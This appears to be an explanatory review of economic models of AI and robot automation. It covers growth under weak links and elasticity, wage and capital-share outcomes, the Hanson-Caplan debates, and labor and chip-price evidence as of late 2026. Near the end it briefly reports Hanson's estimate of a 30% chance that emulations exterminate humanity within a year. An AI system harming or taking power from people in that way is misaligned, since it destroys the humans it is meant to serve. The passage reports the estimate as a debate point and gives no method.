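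Hanson's post assumes full automation of goods production. His AK economy grows at a fast but steady rate if A is constant, and growth becomes a Type I explosion if technology also improves. He doesn't rely on automated research, although an emulated scientist could provide it. His preferred route to automation, copying whole human brains, is the least exposed to weak links because an emulation with a good enough robot body could take over every part of a worker's job at once, whereas AI that enters the economy task by task could not.

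Some bottlenecks would remain even under full automation. Computing speed has risen by a factor of about 10¹¹ since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient and face a physical limit on how much heat they can turn into work. If a superintelligence could improve only some tasks, the others would limit economic growth.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds the Baumol objection relatively weak, because automating most of the economy would bring enormous temporary gains even if some work still required humans. The size of those gains would depend on the elasticity. The paper puts the chance of explosive growth this century at about even, given near-complete automation.

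### How much difference the elasticity makes

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a simple formula for this. Suppose that tasks that now account for a share s of GDP become free and unlimited, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity. The formula gives these multiples of current GDP:

| What becomes free | σ = .3 | σ = .5 | σ = .75 |
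|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive labor (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at .3. Studies of how easily capital replaces labor mostly find values between .3 and .7, and in Jones and Tonetti's model the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the measured one, because firms can also respond by automating more. They also point to computers, whose share of US business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as computing power grew enormously. But nobody has measured the elasticity for an economy in which machines do nearly everything, and the bottom row shows how much the results depend on it.

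The 19% gain from free cognitive labor is also low because the assumption that "nothing else changes" leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, labor in those jobs would double and the same model would give a gain of about 48%. Retraining on that scale would take years, so the lower figure may describe the start of the transition and the higher one a later stage.

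### What automation did for past growth

Jones and Tonetti also tried to measure how much of past growth came from automation. They used total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labor and capital do not explain. In US private business it grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023.

It is hard to find out which tasks machines did in which year. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. The tool first listed 100 to 150 essential tasks per sector that people could in principle do and that already existed decades ago. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

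Jones and Tonetti further assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labor costs first. From this they infer that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. Everything else together, including people's own improvement, contributed about −0.1% a year. Machines earned 35% of income on average, so

−0.1 + .35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2

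which is the observed growth rate. They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but firms had never automated another task after 1950. The machines' work would have become so cheap that the capital share fell to almost zero, and 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared with it. In the computer industry, with automation frozen in 1987, the loss is only 20%.

The 87% estimate is uncertain. It falls to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134%, more than all the growth that occurred, with an elasticity of 0.5. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the estimated lead of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti report no figure for lost growth in that case. They plan to repeat the ChatGPT exercise many times to see how much its answers vary. An early version of the work gave a much lower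 figure. In *Past Automation and Future*, a summary of their February 2026 talk, Balsinde writes that automation explains around half of past growth.

### Two simulations of the future

To model future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and part of that output pays for more research. They run the model with two sets of numbers.

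If machines keep improving at the rate seen in private business as a whole, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. Over those decades, the results are nearly the same whether machines can eventually do every task or 3% of tasks always require people. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer sector, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

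In the slow simulation, growth eventually climbs to 19% a year if human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear. Slightly faster automation would make growth explosive. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, this happens when about 1.75% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, and they measured a rate of 1.7%. ChatGPT's estimates are too imprecise to distinguish the two rates, so the model is a much better guide to the next few decades than to the long run.

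These figures come from the 29 March 2026 version, and some have changed since. The elasticity was .5 in Jones and Tonetti's January slides, .3 in March and .2 in a later version that the blog Bayesian Investor discussed in July. Growth in the fast simulation now reaches 13% by 2040. Jones (2026) sums up the argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* by saying that an explosion could happen "but slowly". He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

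### The critics

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. In the model, ideas improve machines in a fixed pattern across tasks, whereas firms would have good reason to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and its numbers come from decades when AI barely mattered. Coey also suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment, much as Hanson added machine workers to human ones.

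The point about aiming research at bottlenecks seems the strongest, because automating a task becomes more profitable as the task becomes scarcer. Digital workers would change less than it might seem, because Jones and Tonetti already let machines replace people completely within a task. The disagreement is therefore about how soon machines can do the last tasks, many of which are physical.

The blogger Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general labor about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some work may stay human for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any such work that the economy needs in order to grow. After that, energy and other physical inputs would be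 the weak links, and the elasticity between human and machine tasks would no longer matter.

Much of this assumes that AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones. Bayesian Investor cites research on robot dexterity and argues that only fairly ordinary hardware engineering remains. That may be right, but factories would still have to build very large numbers of robots, with little time to do so before 2030. The criticism of the data is more convincing, because Jones and Tonetti's series end between 2017 and 2023 and could hardly show a break that began with recent AI.

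Other models also allow faster growth while keeping weak links. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn from the data that production generates, and automation spreads until capital does practically everything, even when tasks substitute poorly for one another. Growth under a low elasticity of substitution can therefore be fast or slow, depending on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks.

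### The evidence by late 2026

AI had so far done little for measured growth. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes to imports, and by about 0.6% together with the stock market boom. The growth models are about the work AI does rather than spending on it, so Furman's description of the signs of productivity gains as "debatable and not large" is more relevant to them. Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation starts with growth already at 4.2%, so its timing looks at least some years early. Furman's evidence fits the slow simulation and a fast takeoff that begins with capable robots around 2030 equally well.

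An explosion driven by research should show up first inside AI companies. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) covers Google DeepMind's report that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 29 November) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

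Both statements could be true. Things may have changed in a few weeks, or AI may be doing much of the work that keeps progress on its old trend as the research gets harder. Conversable Economist similarly suggests that the great inventions of the past 150 years may all have been necessary just to keep US growth at 2%.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the weak-link argument to AI research itself. More efficient AI lets a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, and more capable AI lets them do tasks that only people could do before. Sustained acceleration needs both. If the number of human-only tasks falls too slowly, people limit progress however many automated researchers there are. Judging by DeepMind's 88%, people still seemed to be involved in most of the work in October 2026, even where AI did nearly all the typing.

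## Wages and the income of capital when machines can do the work

Workers do not automatically share in fast growth. The average wage equals output per worker (counting only people as workers) times the labor share. If output per worker rises tenfold while the labor share falls from 60% to 3%, wages halve. If output per worker rises a hundredfold with the same fall in the labor share, wages rise fivefold.

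Economists largely agree that full automation would raise output and lower the labor share. They disagree about which effect is larger, mostly because they make different assumptions about how closely machines can replace people, what the machines cost and what else is scarce.

### Robots that replace workers one for one

Hoon (2019), in *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines*, a chapter for a book by Edmund Phelps and co-authors, gets the bleakest result from an assumption very close to Hanson's. An "additive" robot does exactly what a worker does, so output depends on conventional machines K and on the sum of robots R and people H:

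Y = F(K, R + H)

Owners can turn a machine into a robot and back at no cost, and they keep converting until both earn the same return. Each conversion leaves more workers sharing less equipment, so the wage drops at once. From then on, owners invest in equipment and robots in fixed proportion. Equipment per worker never recovers, so the wage doesn't either, however rich the economy becomes.

Suppose, for illustration, that the production function has exponents of one third on equipment and two thirds on labor, that each person starts with four units of equipment, and that one unit can be converted into one robot. Output immediately rises by two thirds, human workers' share of it falls from 67% to 20%, and the wage halves. The return to capital, before depreciation, quadruples from 13% to 53%. If a robot cost eight units of equipment, nobody would gain from converting any, and wages would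 not fall.

The high price of robots protects wages only temporarily. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek point out that rising wages eventually make robots worth building, even if robots never get cheaper. After that, more capital no longer raises wages. Better general technology still raises them, while cheaper robots lower them.

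Hoon gets a much better result for wages with "multiplicative" robots, which make each worker more productive, such as software that helps a doctor search medical databases. Wages may fall at first, but then they keep rising as people invest.

### A fall that can last a generation

Wages can also fall and then recover. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) models an economy in which robots compete with people, but both need traditional capital such as buildings and ordinary machines. More robots make that capital more profitable, so owners build more of it, which eventually raises the demand for human workers too. Only capitalists save in this model.

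In one fairly optimistic scenario, the elasticity of substitution between robots and people is 2.5 and robots become three times as productive. Investors at first put their money into robots instead of traditional capital, which takes fourteen years to regain its old level. Wages stay below their starting point for twenty years. In the long run, output rises 71% and the labor share falls from 61% to 44%, so the wage ends up 24% higher. Over the whole path, workers still lose the equivalent of about 1% of their initial consumption, because the years of lower wages come first.

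In other scenarios the slump lasts from 20 to more than 50 years, which can span a whole working life. If robots replace only low-skilled workers, those workers' pay falls by 26 to 56% in the long run, while skilled workers' pay rises by 56 to 157%. If robots are perfect substitutes for workers, wages never return to their starting level.

These durations are illustrations rather than forecasts. Berg and colleagues found no statistical estimate of how easily robots replace people, so they tried a wide range of values.

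### When the last human tasks disappear

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity, measured roughly by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines take over the simplest tasks first. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so the tasks that humans still do limit total output.

Weak links raise wages only while there is enough capital. If machines can do 90% of tasks, labor stays scarce only when there are more than nine units of capital for each unit of labor, because capital has to cover nine times as many tasks as labor does. With less capital, some people do the same tasks as machines, and everyone earns what a unit of capital earns. This threshold doesn't depend on the elasticity.

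As machines take over more tasks, total wages can rise and then fall abruptly. With ten units of capital per unit of labor and an elasticity of .2, total wages keep rising until machines do more than 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines do 91%.

Over time, wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh's formulas and parameters give the following long-run results, if some tasks always remain:

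| Remaining tasks automated each year | Wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| More than 18% | Wages fall, then stagnate |

Jones and Tonetti measured 1.7% a year, far below the range that would endanger wages. But if human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually do them all and wages collapse, however much people save. In a simulation that reaches full automation after twenty years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before that point. In another, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages also collapse, but start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up.

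Hanson's condition for falling wages is easier to meet than Korinek and Suh's. In his version with many jobs, wages fall if there is any limit to people's advantage over machines, even if people stay better at some jobs forever. In Korinek and Suh's model, a machine either can't do a task at all or does it as well as a person, so wages depend on whether the tasks only people can do run out. After the collapse, wages in their model settle at a constant level, whereas wages in Hanson's keep falling because computers keep getting cheaper.

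That final level is the weakest part of Korinek and Suh's results, because their model shows how wages could collapse but can't predict how far. Their parameters imply a wage about 64% below its starting point. Trammell (2025) objects in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that other formulas fit today's economy equally well and give a completely different final wage. Korinek accepted the point, and his review with Trammell repeats it.

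### Slight differences, scarce land and diverted tools

A common argument that wages will fall is that nobody will hire a person when a robot can do the same work for the price of a little electricity. Trammell replies that the electricity would become valuable because it could produce so much. He compares the arrival of robots to population growth. If the number of workers and the amount of equipment both double, each worker can earn as much as before.

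If robots are even slightly different from people, wages can rise a great deal. Suppose the production function is Y = (√K + √L)², which has an elasticity of substitution of 2, and L stays at 1. When capital grows from 4 to 400, output rises from 9 to 441 and the wage rises from 3 to 21, although the labor share falls from 33% to 5%. The wage rises because machines become so plentiful, even though capital could produce without any people.

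Natural resources can reverse this result, since robots and people have to share them. If robots are perfect substitutes for people and only machines improve, wages fall toward zero. But natural resources earn less than 5% of income today. If their share stays constant at 5%, wages still rise in Trammell and Korinek's formula as long as the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 20. Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic. When scarce resources have a 10% share, wages in their slowest scenario peak after about ten years, even though some tasks are always left to people.

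Wages also depend on which technology improves. Suppose some factories use only robots and others use people working with equipment. When the robot factories improve, owners move capital into them, leaving workers in the human factories with less equipment. If equipment earns a third of income in the human factories, technology there has to improve more than half as fast as the robots do, or wages fall. This seems a more serious threat to wages than land, because companies have little reason to improve tools for human workers once robots are the better investment.

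### The capital share and the return to capital

The capital share can rise without each dollar invested earning more. The share equals the return to capital, before subtracting depreciation, times the value of capital measured in years of output. If capital is worth three years of output and earns 11% a year, its share is a third. The share can double because the return doubles or because people own twice as much capital relative to output.

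| Model | Wages | Capital share | Return to capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Fall with computer prices | Rises | Constant by assumption |
| Hoon, additive robots | Drop at once and stay down | Approaches 100% | Jumps once and stays up |
| Berg and colleagues, elasticity 2.5 | Fall for years, then end 24% higher | From 39% to 56% | Rises, then returns to its old level |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | Collapse, then stay flat | Approaches 100% | Rises to a new constant level |
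| Korinek and Suh, scarce resources | Peak, then fall to a constant level | Rises, then levels off | Settles at what savers require |
| Trammell and Korinek, imperfect substitutes, no scarce resources | Rise fast | Approaches 100% | Rises as machines improve |

The return on capital matters most to people who start with little. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, it is about 6% a year after depreciation at the start and 40% after full automation. Savings double in about twelve years at 6% and about two years at 40%.

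The return to capital also affects how fast wages fall. In Hanson's model the interest rate stays constant, so the wage falls as fast as the price of a machine worker, by 34.7% a year. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, cheaper robots raise the return to all capital, so each robot has to earn more relative to its price. With the same fall in robot prices, technology growth of 1% and an exponent of one third on equipment, wages in that model fall by only about 11% a year.

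### Who owns the machines

Hanson is optimistic about humans because their incomes can rise while their wages fall, provided they keep a fixed fraction of the capital. Consider someone who earns $50,000 and owns $100,000 of shares, in an economy with Hanson's 45% growth and a return of 50%. The shares earn $50,000 in the first year, of which the owner must reinvest $45,000 to keep up with the economy and can spend $5,000. If wages halve every two years, this person's spendable income falls by about a third, recovers after five years and then grows very fast. Someone with the same job and no shares earns about $8,800 a year after five years.

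Keeping a fixed fraction therefore takes discipline as well as initial wealth. Berg and colleagues note that most regular wage earners in the US live from one paycheck to the next.

When Hanson and his colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, discussed wages in 2011, both expected intelligent machines to push pay down to subsistence for humans and robots alike (Econlib, 2011). Caplan stressed that humans would still consume much more than subsistence because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. His slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist known for his optimism about population growth.

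ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan’s Case For Socialism* replied that the slogan should be Simon for capital and Malthus for labor. This is more accurate because a person who owns nothing is in the same position as the robots, or a worse one. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that a robot's subsistence probably costs less than a human's, and another that rents would soar. Caplan accepted the main point in an exam answer on Econlib (2013). He wrote that if anyone could copy a perfect substitute for labor at no cost, owners would receive all output, and people with only their labor to sell would starve without charity or redistribution.

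A commenter answered that penniless humans could work for each other, so their wages need not fall to zero. But they would still need land to live on and grow food, and landowners could rent that land to robots instead.

Redistribution would cost little relative to output. In the opening example, output rises from 100 to 1,000 while wages fall from 60 to 30. A tax of about 3% on capital's income of 970 would make up the workers' loss. Trammell suggests full automation might even increase redistribution, because taxing the owners of robots would not discourage talented people from working. One of his readers worried that the owners would also hold most of the political power, in which case workers might not get even the 3%.

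In a debate at the Soho Forum (2016), a debate series in New York, Hanson argued against Caplan that robots would "eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages." According to a reader's comment at Econlib (2016), when Hanson asked what computers would never do, Caplan named original arguments and original music. AI has since proved theorems that no person had managed to prove, so the first example has failed. People may still prefer human musicians, but that is a matter of taste rather than ability.

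Caplan and Hanson also argued about the word "dominate". Caplan had compared human owners to shareholders, whom nobody considers dominated by their company's workers. In *Against Robotic Panic* (Bet On It), he recalls that Hanson used the word in a weaker sense, in which tractors already dominate farming. Hanson had written in *Caplan on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias) that humans could own most of the emulation economy for a while and live as its retirees.

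The more important disagreement was over who would own the wealth. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* says that Hanson expected humans' share of income to fall slowly, while Caplan thought humans would keep all the wealth because emulations would be slaves who owned nothing. Hanson replied that slavery has been rare in history and that the most productive people today don't work under threat of pain. Property is only as secure as the legal system that protects it, and Caplan reports that Hanson put the chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year at 30%.

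Caplan also doubted the growth that is supposed to make the owners rich. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* quotes him as saying he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate, given obstacles such as zoning. Hanson answered that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. In Bet On It's *The Age of Em*, Caplan replied that for the economy to double every month, obstacles would have to be overcome faster and faster, and that Hanson was applying growth theory to a situation it was never designed for.

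If Caplan is right about growth, workers could be worse off than in Hanson's forecast. If wages still halved every two years but growth were 6%, the person with $100,000 of shares would need about 40 years instead of five to regain the lost income. But the obstacles that slow growth would probably also slow the spread of machine workers, giving people more time to save.

### Jobs, pay and chip prices in late 2026

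The wage collapses that the models describe had not happened by late 2026. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) gives Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count is a rough guide, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or replace people without announcing it.

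Goldman also estimates that there are 319,000 more construction jobs tied to data centers than the trend would predict. These jobs can offset the layoffs only temporarily, because they end when construction is finished, like the machine builders' work in Ricardo's example.

Evidence on pay and income shares also shows no dramatic change. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found only modest productivity gains from language models. They also report that, in data up to 2025, growth was not speeding up and any rise in capital's share of income was modest and easily explained by other causes. Studies of particular jobs have found that AI narrows the gap between strong and weak performers in coding, writing and customer service, but widens it in debating and among entrepreneurs in developing countries.

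Hardware prices have risen, contrary to Hanson's forecast. His wage result depends on machine workers getting steadily cheaper, but demand from AI data centers has made memory chips scarce. The market researcher IDC forecasts that the average smartphone price will rise by about 29%, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). Hanson took the path of computer prices as given, but the shortage shows that it depends on how many machines people are trying to build.

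A temporary shortage would matter little for wages in Hanson's model. If the price of a machine worker rose 29% once and then resumed halving every two years, the ceiling on wages would fall to any given level about nine months later than it otherwise would. Phone prices are also a poor measure of what machine labor costs. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given AI ability has roughly halved each year, which could more than offset expensive chips. A lasting shortage of chips or energy would be a bigger problem for Hanson's forecast, because it would keep machine workers expensive.

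Low unemployment and stable pay can't refute the forecast, because Hanson also expected wages to rise while machines did only some of the work. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages are still rising steadily when machines do 75% of tasks, even though a collapse is close. The same data also fit a future in which human tasks never run out. It would be more useful to compare a worker's pay with the full yearly cost of a machine that can do the worker's entire job without human help.
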